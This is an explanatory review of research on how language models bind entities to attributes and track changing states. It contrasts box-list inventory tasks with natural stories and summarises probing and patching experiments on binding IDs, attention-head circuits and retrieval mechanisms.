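# Entity Binding and State Tracking in Language Models: Inventory Tasks and Natural Narratives

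## What are entity binding and state tracking, and how do inventory tasks differ from stories?

Readers rely on entity binding and state tracking to follow a text. Researchers study both skills in language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. An *entity* is a person, object or place that a text refers to. *Binding* means connecting an entity with its own attribute or location rather than another entity's. *State tracking* means updating those connections as events in the text change them. Most of what researchers know about how models do either comes from artificial material, such as lists of boxes and their contents or sentences generated by a small game simulator. These findings don't show whether models do the same thing when they read stories, which is harder to test.

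Binding becomes a problem as soon as a text contains two things of the same kind. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a passage in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks for Bob's city. A model that represented only two people and two countries, without linking them, would have to guess. Training can supply Bangkok as the capital of Thailand, but only the passage connects this Bob with Thailand, so the model has to make that connection in the temporary numbers it computes while reading.

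State tracking also involves change over time. *Reasoning about Actions and State Changes by Injecting Commonsense Knowledge* (2018), a study of texts about processes, defines an entity's state as the values of all its tracked properties. For example, after some step, the water exists and its location is the turbine. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) use a recipe to show that a reader must notice that "a bowl" introduces something new, recognise that "a light batter" and "the final batter" are the same thing (coreference), and follow what happens to the eggs. Only the last of these is state tracking, but it depends on the other two.

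Researchers often use "entity tracking" for both binding and state tracking, which causes some confusion. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat binding as the prerequisite for state tracking, concerned only with states that don't change. They point out that earlier work on the internals of full-sized models had not gone beyond binding.

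Psychologists who study reading say that a successful reader builds a *situation model*. *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension* (Zwaan, 2015) describes this as a mental representation of the state of affairs in a text, and not only of the text itself. In Zwaan's version, the model links events along at least five dimensions (time, space, entity, causation and motivation), but a list of boxes involves little beyond entity and space.

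### Looking inside a model

Language models have no built-in slot for each character or object. *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity* (2022), by Schuster and Linzen, makes this point about GPT-2 and GPT-3. Researchers therefore have to look for binding in the models' general-purpose components.

A model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer updates every token's vector, and this running vector is called the token's *residual stream*. Inside the layers, components called *attention heads* select other tokens for each token and copy over some of the information in their vectors. In GPT-style models, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "Box 1" near the start of a prompt cannot reflect a question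 at the end.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from these vectors, such as whether a beaker is empty. A powerful classifier can compute the answer itself, so Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used a linear probe, which could read out a state the model had already computed but could not compute one from the words.

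*Patching*, or an interchange intervention, changes the model's computation instead of reading it. Feng and Steinhardt run the model on the original prompt and save its vectors. They then run it on a *counterfactual prompt*, an altered version in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of Italy. They replace the vector for "France" in the first run with the vector for "Italy" from the second, leave the rest of the first run unchanged, and ask where Alice lives. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome while the answer for Bob remains Bangkok, the vector at that position carried Alice's country.

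A *circuit* is the set of components that produce a given behaviour. Tang and colleagues looked for one by patching attention heads one at a time and selecting those with the largest effect on the probability of the correct object.

### Five kinds of test material

| Material | Where the words come from | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Box list | Fixed templates | The spoon is in Box 0, the candle is in Box 1. Move the spoon from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the |
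| Simulator text | Usually a grammar attached to a simulated world | Priya went to the cellar. Priya took the lantern. Priya went to the attic. Where is the lantern? |
| Templated story | Story sentences with slots for names, objects and places | Nora began packing. She put a torch into the rucksack, then moved it to the suitcase. |
| Story written by a model | A language model | Old Tobias slipped the compass into his coat, unaware that the lining had torn, and set off for the harbour. |
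| Human-written narrative | A person | My aunt kept the good scissors in the piano stool, which is where we looked first, and where, it being August, they were not. |

The standard box list is the *boxes task* of Kim and Schuster. It describes seven boxes, each with room for three objects from a pool of 100 everyday nouns, and then lists up to twelve random operations that put objects in, remove them or move them. The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains" and the model must complete it. Kim and Schuster ask about every box before the first operation and again after each one, which makes 91 test items per scenario. Many of these items are easy because the model can copy the opening description for any box that no operation has affected. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, therefore report accuracy separately for each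 number of operations affecting the box.

Inventory tasks are deliberately artificial, to make it harder for a model to answer correctly without tracking the objects. Eggs in recipes often end up in a bowl, and a model may have learned that from other recipes without following the one in front of it. In a puzzle about beakers, the word "drain" can reveal that a beaker is empty, whatever it held before. But a book is no more likely to be in Box 4 than in any other box. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) argue in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* that this design makes the task closer to executing a program than to reading. Kim and Schuster had already granted that most people could not hold seven boxes in memory, but they argue that a model can look back at every token, so the fair comparison is with a person who may reread the list.

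Simulator text includes people and places but little else. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) presents bAbI, a set of question-answering tasks. A program executes commands such as "joe get football", and a simple grammar turns each command into a sentence, varying the wording by replacing "get" with "picked up" or "grabbed". The vocabulary is about 150 words. A typical task has four people, six locations and three objects, and pronouns appear only in tasks devoted to them. Weston and colleagues say the tasks are no substitute for real data. *TextWorld* (Côté and colleagues, 2018) also uses a grammar, but it generates text adventure games in which the player sees only part of the world, so some facts stay unknown.

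Alchemy, a dataset about beakers of coloured liquid, is only partly simulated. In *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections*, Long, Pasupat and Liang (2016) had a program generate the sequence of beaker states but paid crowd workers to write the instructions in between. The workers added less variety than one might expect. Long and colleagues struggled to get language that depended on context, because "beaker 2" is clearer than "it" and hardly longer, and they had to modify their miniature worlds to encourage more of it. Templates are therefore only part of the reason toy worlds contain few pronouns, since people also tend to avoid pronouns when every object has a number.

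Drożdż and Heilbron use templated stories that they call naturalistic, and the stories are more naturalistic than a list of boxes. For example, a woman tidies her room, puts a key into a basket, notices a photo there and glances out of the window. But a program fills the slots from six names, twelve objects and four locations, the events follow a fixed structure, and the only thing that changes about an object is its location. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that the stories remain controlled compared with natural discourse.

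Stories written by a language model don't follow a fixed template, but they may favour phrasings that are easy for the model being tested, since both are the same kind of system. Human-written stories avoid this problem, but neither kind comes with correct answers. A simulator records where an object such as a football is after every sentence, while someone has to read a story to decide where the object is.

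### The same events as a list and as a story

Suppose a biscuit tin holds a ring, a drawer holds a letter and a coat pocket holds a key. With the tin as Box 0, the drawer as Box 1 and the pocket as Box 2, a box list might run:

> The ring is in Box 0, the letter is in Box 1, the key is in Box 2. Move the ring from Box 0 to Box 2. Remove the key from Box 2. Move the letter from Box 1 to Box 0. Box 2 contains the

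And a story with the same facts:

> Marta's ring was in the biscuit tin, her brother's letter in the desk drawer and the key to the shed in her coat pocket. She slipped the ring in beside the key. It had been raining since lunch, and the path to the shed was mostly mud. The shed door opened on the second try, and she left the wretched thing hanging in the lock. Back indoors, she folded what he had written into the tin and closed the lid.

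The list and the story both end with the ring in the pocket, the letter in the tin and nothing in the drawer. The list uses the same name for each object throughout, but in the story Marta becomes "she", the letter becomes "what he had written" and the key becomes "the wretched thing". A model reading the story therefore has to work out what each phrase refers to before it can update the state of anything.

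Most of the changes in the story are also implied. The story never says that Marta takes the ring out of the tin, the key out of the pocket or the letter out of the drawer. The second sentence doesn't name the ring's destination, and a reader has to remember where the key is. Simulator text also leaves some changes implied. In an example from Li and colleagues, a player picks up the only key in a chest, and the text doesn't mention that the chest is now empty. In a bAbI-style example from Liu's *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026), Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden. The ball goes with her, although the sentence about the walk mentions only Mary. The standard box list, by contrast, states where each moved object comes from and where it goes.

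The gaps between mentions also differ. In the list, 27 words separate the two mentions of the letter, and all of them are about boxes. In the story, 58 words separate them, including a sentence about the weather in which nothing is moved.

World knowledge helps the reader work out what the story's phrases refer to. A door cannot hang in a lock, so "the wretched thing" must be the key. The same knowledge makes the story a worse test, because a model might answer correctly from what usually happens to keys rather than from the story. Drożdż and Heilbron address this by filling their templates with nonsense words such as "pothlard" and with absurd objects, so a person tidying a room may put a volcano into a basket.

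The list and the story also end differently. The list stops at "Box 2 contains the", so the model has to answer at a known token, and researchers can take their measurements there. Tang and colleagues trained their main probes on that last "the". Marta's story ends without a point where the model has to answer. A researcher can add a question, which turns the reading back into a quiz, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to two continuations, one that fits the events and one that doesn't. Drożdż and Heilbron use both methods.

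### Three meanings of "the same means"

Drożdż and Heilbron do not settle whether the circuits found in structured tasks also operate in more naturalistic text. The answer depends on what counts as the same mechanism, and researchers could accept any of three standards.

The loosest standard is equal accuracy on stories and lists. Different methods can produce the same answers, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that the model processes both in the same way. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, distinguishes three ways in which a model can retrieve a bound entity: by its group's place in the order of mention, by the entity named in the question, or by a direct pointer to the answer. When all three work correctly, they give the same answer. Kim and Schuster acknowledge that the models they tested may differ in accuracy on boxes because of some other ability, such as combining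 the meanings of words into the meaning of a sentence, rather than tracking itself.

A stricter standard is that a probe can read the letter's location from the model's vectors whether the model has processed the list or the story. This is better evidence than matching scores because it concerns the model's internals, but it can still mislead badly, as Liu's experiment on bAbI stories shows most clearly. A linear probe trained to name each object's location from the vectors of Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, was right 42.0% of the time. A more elaborate decoder reached 98.1%. It estimated where each person was and who held what, carried those estimates from sentence to sentence, and applied a hand-written rule that a held object is wherever its holder is. The same kind of decoder reached 98.5% when Liu gave it only the input embeddings of the current sentence, which are the vectors that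 represent words before the model's layers process them. The decoder could evidently do the tracking without any processing by the model's layers. Even when a probe is too simple to do the tracking itself, the information it finds may be information the model never uses.

The strictest standard is that the same internal signal must have the same causal effect. Li and colleagues ran a test of this type within Alchemy. They used two texts describing the same beakers, with the first beaker then drained in one text and the second beaker drained in the other. They took the vectors for the second beaker from the second text and patched them into the model's run on the first. Neither text had both beakers empty, but after the patch, 75.4% of the instructions that the model, T5, generated made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two texts without a patch. This shows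 that the model was using those vectors, which a probe could not have established. For this test, Li and colleagues replaced the crowd workers' instructions with synthetic ones so that a program could check the output.

To meet this standard for lists and stories, researchers would have to take the signal that ties the letter to its box in the list, patch it into Marta's story, and show that the answer about the letter changes as predicted. Feng and Steinhardt did a similar transfer between synthetic tasks. They found that binding vectors, which mark an entity and its attribute as a pair, still worked when moved from one task to another. Finding the same attention heads active in both texts would not be enough, because Tang and colleagues found that the same components can serve different functions and that separate components can do the same job.

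Passing the strictest test would not guarantee that a model does equally well on both kinds of text, either. It could use the same mechanism for both and still do worse on stories if that mechanism works poorly across a 58-word gap or when a key is called "the wretched thing".

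## How does a model link an object to its box in a list?

Before researchers can patch a binding signal from a list into a story, they have to find one in a list. This is easiest when nothing in the list moves, because the model only has to link each object to its box. With two or three pairs, a model seems to number them and look up the number. The process is more complicated than early results suggested, though, because with twenty pairs, numbering alone explains little of what happens in the middle of the list.

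### A binding ID added to each vector

Feng and Steinhardt propose that a model attaches a shared abstract label, a *binding ID*, to both members of each pair in a text. In their passage about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, the vectors for "Alice" and "France" carry one ID, and the vectors for "Bob" and "Thailand" carry another. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches Bob's. The ID doesn't depend on the names or countries, so Carol would have the same ID if she replaced Bob in the passage.

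Attaching an ID is simple addition. If *e* is an entity, *a* an attribute and *k* the number of the pair, counting from 0, then:

> vector for the entity = f_E(e) + b_E(k)
>
> vector for the attribute = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f stands for the content (who or what the word refers to) and b for the binding ID. Entities and attributes have separate sets of IDs, so b_E(0) and b_A(0) are different vectors, but the model matches them to each other.

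The previous section described a patch in which Italy replaced France and Alice's city became Rome. That patch is part of a test that Feng and Steinhardt call *factorizability*. Italy takes France's place beside Alice because each country is in the first pair of its own prompt, so both carry the same ID. Feng and Steinhardt also replaced both members of a pair at once. LLaMA-30B, the model they used for most experiments, then matched the new person with the new country. When they asked about the original person, the model spread its probability roughly evenly over the possible answers.

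Feng and Steinhardt also tested *position independence*, meaning that the model does not rely on a country's location in the text to find it. LLaMA models apply position information separately at every layer, when attention compares tokens, so researchers can change a vector's apparent position without altering the vector itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names' vectors until they had swapped. The answers barely changed, whereas they would have switched if the model had used position to link names to countries. Moving the countries' vectors had a small effect, making whichever country appeared to come later more probable, regardless of whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias unrelated to binding and correct for it when they calculate accuracy.

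These two tests fit the idea of binding IDs without isolating one. Nobody can read the ID directly off the vector for "France", because the model has already added it to the content. Feng and Steinhardt got around this by averaging, over 500 samples, the difference between the vectors of countries in the second pair and those in the first. The content of the particular countries cancels out, which leaves b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should exchange the two IDs without changing the countries:

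| Word | Vector in the normal run | Vector after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice + b_E(0) | Alice + b_E(0) |
| France | France + b_A(0) | France + b_A(1) |
| Bob | Bob + b_E(1) | Bob + b_E(1) |
| Thailand | Thailand + b_A(1) | Thailand + b_A(0) |

Exchanging the two countries' IDs should make the model answer Thailand for Alice and France for Bob. It gave those answers, and its accuracy, scored against the original text, fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Exchanging the two names' IDs had the same effect. Exchanging the IDs of both names and countries made the original pairs match again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the IDs to link names to countries, because the researchers predicted a specific wrong answer and produced it by changing only the IDs.

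The distance between binding IDs also matters. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between two pairs' IDs, which reduced the model to guessing, and then added new IDs made by combining existing ones. The model linked the pairs correctly when the new IDs were far enough apart, but confused them when the IDs were close together. Long lists could be harder for this reason, since more IDs have to share the same space.

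The transfer between tasks mentioned earlier was good but uneven. In a three-pair version of the capitals task, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, IDs estimated from the task itself gave 88%. IDs from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 87%, so binding does not require the name and country to share a clause. IDs from sentences about favourite foods gave 80%, and IDs from coloured shapes gave 71%. IDs from short biographies, from which the model had to infer an occupation, gave only 47%. The biographies were the most natural texts in the set, but each description runs over many tokens, which doesn't suit a method that edits the vector of one word.

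In some prompts, a model links two items without binding IDs, by storing one in the vectors for the other. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*. They gave Tulu-13B, a LLaMA model with further training on instructions, a list of lettered answers followed by a film review to classify. "Negative" was labeled C in one prompt and A in another. Copying the vectors for the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it from one prompt to the other was almost enough to switch the letter in the model's answer. "Negative" came first in both lists, so its content and binding ID should have been identical. The vectors must therefore have contained the letter itself.

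### IDs that follow the order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that binding IDs in box lists largely reflect list order, though in principle they could be any vectors that differ from one another. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes. One list began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They collected the vector for the box's letter in the question at the end of each list, then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, most clearly around layer 8, the vectors lined up along one direction in the order of their boxes in the list. A vector's value along this direction is its *order ID*.

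Dai and colleagues changed a model's answer by changing the order ID. For a question about Box Z, which held the coffee, they moved the vector for "Z" in equal steps along the direction that encodes order. One step changed the answer to "stone", the next object in the list, and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps still gave "map", and four gave "string", skipping the coat in between. They explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so equal steps can land in the same range twice or jump over one. Across many lists, more steps generally moved the answer further down the list, and after three steps the most common answer was the object three places later. Dai and colleagues found similar directions in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia.

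A box's order of mention is different from its location in the text. Adding a phrase like "I see that" before the list moves every box to a later token but doesn't change their order. Order IDs had almost no correlation with the length of such phrases and a strong correlation with the order of the boxes. This also explains how Feng and Steinhardt could move the vectors around without changing the answers, since the vectors already encoded the order by then.

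Matching order IDs don't prove that a model has bound two things. Dai and colleagues rewrote the lists so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The order IDs of the apple and Box E still matched almost as well as before. This matters for stories, where nouns often appear side by side without belonging together.

Stories also mention the same entities repeatedly and in changing order. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a related binding signal reflects the order in which a text introduces entities or just word order. Some tests kept the introductions fixed and rearranged the later mentions, while others removed or shuffled attributes. The signal stayed stable, and steering it still changed the model's answers as it had with the unaltered text.

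### The attention heads that find the object

Dai and colleagues studied only the vector in the question. They did not establish how the model computes the order as it processes the list, or which components use that order to find the answer. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) mapped these components in Llama-7B, again with seven boxes and no moves.

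The researchers worked backwards from the answer. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a second list, which had different objects, letters and question. The heads whose replacement most reduced the probability of the correct object formed the first group. The researchers then looked for the heads that fed information to that group, and repeated this step until they had four groups. After they removed heads that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, 72 heads remained.

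Suppose the list contains "the computer is in Box Q" and ends with "Box Q contains the". The groups, in the order in which information passes through them, are:

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The "Q" in the list | Information about the surrounding clause |
| Position detectors | 20 | The "Q" in the question | The position of the matching clause |
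| Position transmitters | 7 | The final "the" | The same position, copied from the "Q" in the question |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The final "the" | The object found at that position, "computer" |

The position transmitters pass the object's position to the value fetchers, which copy "computer" directly from the object's own token, not by way of the box's letter. Later work calls this use of a pointer to find an earlier token a *lookback*.

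Prakash and colleagues checked these roles with pairs of prompts that shared no objects or box letters. In the original prompt, the document is in Box X, the pot is in Box Y and the cross is in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In the counterfactual, the book is in Box A, the cup is in Box B and the computer is in Box C, and the question is about Box C. If a group of heads carries the object's name, patching its output from the counterfactual run into the original run should produce "computer". If it carries a position, the answer should be "cross", the third object in the original list. All 40 value fetchers carried the object. Five of the seven position transmitters and 14 of the 20 position detectors carried position. The researchers could not confirm what the structure readers do and named them after the tokens they attend to.

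The 72-head circuit reached 66% accuracy, the same as the full model, when every other attention head was replaced by its average output. Random sets of 72 heads scored close to zero. However, the circuit is incomplete. Removing the value fetchers reduced its accuracy to zero, while the full model without them scored 19%, a little above chance. Other heads may also contribute, or take over when the usual ones are missing.

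Prakash and colleagues also tested what "position" means to the model. They patched in the position transmitters from altered lists and counted how often the model named the object at the corresponding place. It did so 35% of the time when the altered list began with irrelevant text, and 38% when extra words separated the object from its box. The rate fell to 20% when the list mentioned three additional boxes before the relevant one, and to 18% when the object was described as *not* in the box. They suggest that the model counts associations between objects and boxes from the start of the list and also registers the kind of each association. This fits the order IDs of Dai and colleagues, except that the word "not" should make no difference if only order matters. Even the highest rate is low, which suggests that position is only part of the explanation.

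### One prompt that separates three mechanisms

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked for the rest by testing longer lists, with up to 20 groups of entities. They distinguish three ways of retrieving a bound entity, mentioned in the previous section. These ordinarily lead to the same answer, so the researchers needed a prompt in which the answers would differ.

In their example, the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The counterfactual prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers patch the vector at the last token, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. By then the counterfactual vector should contain whatever the model uses to find "pie". In the original run, each mechanism would turn it into a different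 answer:

| Mechanism | What the vector carries from the counterfactual | Answer in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | The entity in the question, Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer, pie | Pie |
| No effect from the patch | Nothing the model uses | Tea |

The positional mechanism is the counting method from the earlier studies. The lexical mechanism is the most obvious way to answer the question, which is to find Ann and retrieve whatever is paired with her. The reflexive mechanism is stranger because it seems to require the answer before the model has found it.

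The model uses a pointer because information in these models only moves forward. Suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" When the model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't reached "tea" yet, so the vector for "Tim" can't show that Tim loves tea, and searching for a person marked with tea would fail. The model instead creates a pointer to "Tim" and copies it forward to "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer, copies it to the last token and uses it to find "Tim".

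Experiments that block attention between particular tokens support this account. In Gemma 2 2B, the model that Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined most closely, the last token gets its information from the queried entity in the question. Blocking attention from the last token to that entity in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%, and also blocking attention to the token after the entity reduced it to 8%. For questions that rely on the reflexive mechanism, they stopped the entity in the question from attending to its earlier mention and to the token after that mention. Accuracy fell to 6%, because the pointer has to come from the list. For questions that rely on the lexical mechanism, they stopped the entity in the question from attending to any of the entities in the list, and the model still got 90% right because the word in the question was enough.

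If patching produces "pie", the vector might contain the word "pie" instead of a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual so that its answer was "cod", which does not appear in the original prompt. A vector containing the word could still make the model answer "cod", but a pointer would have nothing to point to. The patched model did not answer "cod". It did when the researchers patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer. This showed that the model could output a word absent from the prompt, and that the earlier vector contained only a pointer.

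### How the mechanisms combine

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determines the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounts for only about 20% of the model's answers after patching. Many of the other answers fit none of the three mechanisms exactly but fall close to the position the patch indicated, so the model appears to locate the group approximately. A probe and a plot of the vectors also show that the first and last groups are easy to tell apart, while the middle ones overlap, and that the overlap grows with the number of groups.

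The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more precise and make up for this in the middle of the list. The model relies on the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first in its group, as "Tim" does in "Tim loves tea", and mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer comes last. In groups of three, such as a musician, a genre and an instrument, the model uses both to retrieve the middle item.

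Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let P, L and R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and let n be the number of groups. The score of the candidate answer in group i is:

> score(i) = w_pos × N(i; P, σ(P)²) + w_lex(L) × 1(i = L) + w_ref(R) × 1(i = R)
>
> σ(P) = α(P/n)² + β(P/n) + γ

N is the Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on group P. Its width σ depends on where P is in the list, so it can be narrow at the ends and wide in the middle. 1(i = L) equals 1 for group L and 0 for every other group, so the lexical term adds only to group L's score. The reflexive term does the same for group R. The weights w determine how much each mechanism counts, and the lexical and reflexive weights also vary with the group. If P is 6, L is 10 and R is 14, the scores form a broad hump around group 6 with spikes at 10 and 14.

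To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 patches for every combination of P, L and R, which with 20 groups makes 8,000 combinations. They averaged the model's probabilities for each combination, used 70% of the results to set the weights and the curve, and kept the rest for validation and testing. Their measure of fit, Jensen–Shannon similarity, is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. On the music task with Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

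| Version of the formula | Similarity to the model's output |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with position pointing to exactly one group | 0.85 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Uniform guess over all groups | 0.50 |
| Position only, pointing to exactly one group | 0.44 |

Position alone does worse than a uniform guess because it puts all the probability on a single group, which the measure penalises heavily when the model's answers are spread out. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, position alone and a uniform guess both score about 0.55 on the same task. The full formula scores 0.92 to 0.94 in that model, so the results support combining the mechanisms in both models.

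The formula leaves out some interactions between the signals. When the lexical and positional signals point close together, the lexical signal gets stronger and the positional one gets weaker. The reflexive signal also suppresses a nearby lexical signal. The formula still scores 0.95, so these effects can't matter much for the overall fit.

All these figures come from runs in which patching made the mechanisms disagree, so they measure how often the model's answer matched each one. A 20% share for position does not mean that the model answers only 20% of ordinary questions correctly. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with the lexical or reflexive one, Gemma consistently gave the answer both indicated.

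The pattern is widespread. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on the boxes and music tasks, but ran all ten tasks only on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks range from laboratory experiments to Python dictionaries, but all of them use templates that repeat one kind of statement with different entities. The researchers also inserted filler sentences between the groups, a test of whether binding signals survive outside plain lists.

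### What decides which mechanism a model learns

Further training can improve a model's binding without changing the mechanism behind it. Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B with versions trained further on arithmetic. These versions answered 82% of the box questions correctly, compared with 66% for the original. The original 72 heads, tested alone in the arithmetic models, still reached 72% to 73%. The researchers also mapped each arithmetic model's own circuit and found 175 heads in the same four groups. By their counts, 54 of the original 72 heads kept their roles.

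They then patched vectors from one model into another while both processed the same list. Giving the original Llama the output of the arithmetic models' value fetchers raised its accuracy to those models' level, so the further training had mostly improved the step that retrieves the object.

Further training starts from a model that can already bind, whereas Li and Webb (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, 2026) trained small networks from scratch to see when binding IDs appear. Each example had two pairs and a question, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The real examples used arbitrary tokens in place of these words, and the pairings kept changing so that the network couldn't memorise them. Li and Webb then swapped the binding IDs inside the network and measured how often the answer switched to the other attribute.

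More varied training data made the answer switch more often. It switched 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens and nearly always with larger vocabularies. The researchers also varied how many tokens had a fixed role, appearing only as entities or only as attributes during training. The answer switched every time when no token had a fixed role, but 44% of the time when all of them did. This test used the tokens in the opposite role from training, so part of the drop may come from the network handling unfamiliar input poorly.

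The design of the network mattered much less. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, switched its answer 100% of the time under the best conditions, and so did a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention. The attention heads that Prakash and colleagues found are therefore only one way of implementing binding, and a network can develop binding IDs without them.

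It is hard to say where ordinary text falls on these scales. Its very large vocabulary should favour binding IDs, but its words tend to have fixed roles. For example, "Alice" is nearly always an entity and "friendly" is nearly always an attribute. Li and Webb did not train models on ordinary text, and they tested for binding IDs in general without separating the three retrieval mechanisms.

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) separated positional from lexical retrieval and found that training on images can move a model from the first to the second. They call the lexical mechanism "symbolic", because "lexical" makes little sense for a picture. They trained a small transformer on descriptions such as "red circle and green triangle", followed by a list assigning an item to each shape. The model then had to name the item that went with a colour. Its accuracy was 100%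 on lists of up to eight shapes, the longest it had seen in training, but only 37.2% on longer ones.

The researchers continued training the same model with pictures of the shapes in place of the descriptions, and later with a mixture of pictures and text. They never showed it more than eight shapes at a time, but its accuracy on longer lists, given only as text, rose to 69.5%. Using the patching method from *Mixing Mechanisms*, they found that the text-only model had relied almost entirely on position, while the model trained on images relied mainly on the lexical mechanism.

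The text-only model linked both the colour in the question and the shape in the assignments to positions in the list, then chose the item for which the two positions matched. It did not represent "green circle" as a unit anywhere. After image training, it copied the colour into the vector for the shape, so that one vector held both. A model that matches colours does not need to count positions, which can go wrong when a list is longer than any it has seen.

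Buzeta and colleagues think images had this effect because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, so its location is useless as a clue. They also considered that pictures take up many tokens and so might accustom the model to longer inputs. To test this, they inserted meaningless tokens between the pairs in the text. This raised the text-only model's accuracy on longer lists to 57.5%, but the model still relied mainly on position. Longer inputs evidently help, but they explain only part of the gain from images. A model trained with both images and meaningless tokens did best, at 83.6%.

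The meaningless tokens made the text-only model slightly more lexical. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that the irregularity of natural language may have the same effect on large models during training, which could explain why they use a mixture of mechanisms on box lists. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since random gaps in a list of shapes are a very crude imitation of prose.

The shift also appears in large models, although the evidence is weaker. Buzeta and colleagues used text-only lists to compare three generations of Qwen models with the versions that can process images. The ratio of lexical to positional signal strength was higher in the image version every time, rising from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen 2, from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen 2.5 and from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3. The image versions also had more training overall, so this comparison, unlike the experiment with the small transformer,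 cannot isolate the effect of the images.

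## Does a model keep a running record as objects move?

As objects move, a model can either keep a running record of where everything is, updating it after every sentence, or work out the answer from the earlier sentences when a question comes. Early experiments seemed to show a running record. Later ones suggest that models trained on ordinary text and code mostly work out the answer only when the question comes, and that the way they handle removed objects leads to predictable mistakes.

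### Beakers that mostly stayed the same

Li and colleagues made the early case for a running record using the Alchemy texts. Each text lists the contents of seven beakers, then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix. The researchers trained two language models, BART and T5, to continue these texts, then froze them and trained a linear probe to predict each beaker's final contents. The probe's input was the vectors at the beaker's opening description, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". These vectors can reflect later changes because the encoder in BART and T5 lets information move in both directions, so an instruction can alter the vectors of an earlier description, which can't happen in a GPT-style model.

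The probe on T5 correctly identified the state of 75.5% of the beakers. It worked best when it read a beaker's contents from the colour words in that beaker's own description. When it read them from another beaker's description, it did barely better than always guessing the most common final state, which is right 32.4% of the time. The model therefore seemed to store a separate record for each beaker and keep it up to date.

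Kim and Schuster reanalysed the result and found that most of the beakers were easy for the probe. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% still had their initial contents, which the text states. Another 24.9% had started with liquid and ended up empty, which the probe could infer from an instruction to drain them. Only the remaining 12.4% required both the initial contents and the instructions. The probe was correct for 3.1% of these, compared with 86.8% of the rest.

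Li and colleagues' own error analysis on BART fits this objection well. The probe's error rate was 13.3% for beakers that no instruction had changed and 44.6% for those that had changed. When the probe was wrong, it predicted "empty" 63.2% of the time and the initial contents the other 36.8%. Its output was more or less limited to these two answers, and one of them is right for most beakers.

The linear probe may have been too weak to find an existing record. Li and colleagues also trained BART's decoder, the part that generates text, to write out the final state from the same vectors. It got all seven beakers right 53.5% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. But a decoder that powerful might have computed some of the changes itself.

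The TextWorld results have a similar weakness. The probe on T5 reached 96.9%, but Kim and Schuster point out that always giving the most common answer from the training data reaches 88.5%. They also note that some facts never change in these games (the chest of drawers is always in the bedroom). The information was also less tied to particular objects than in Alchemy. When Li and colleagues read an object's state from mentions of some other object, accuracy on T5 fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%.

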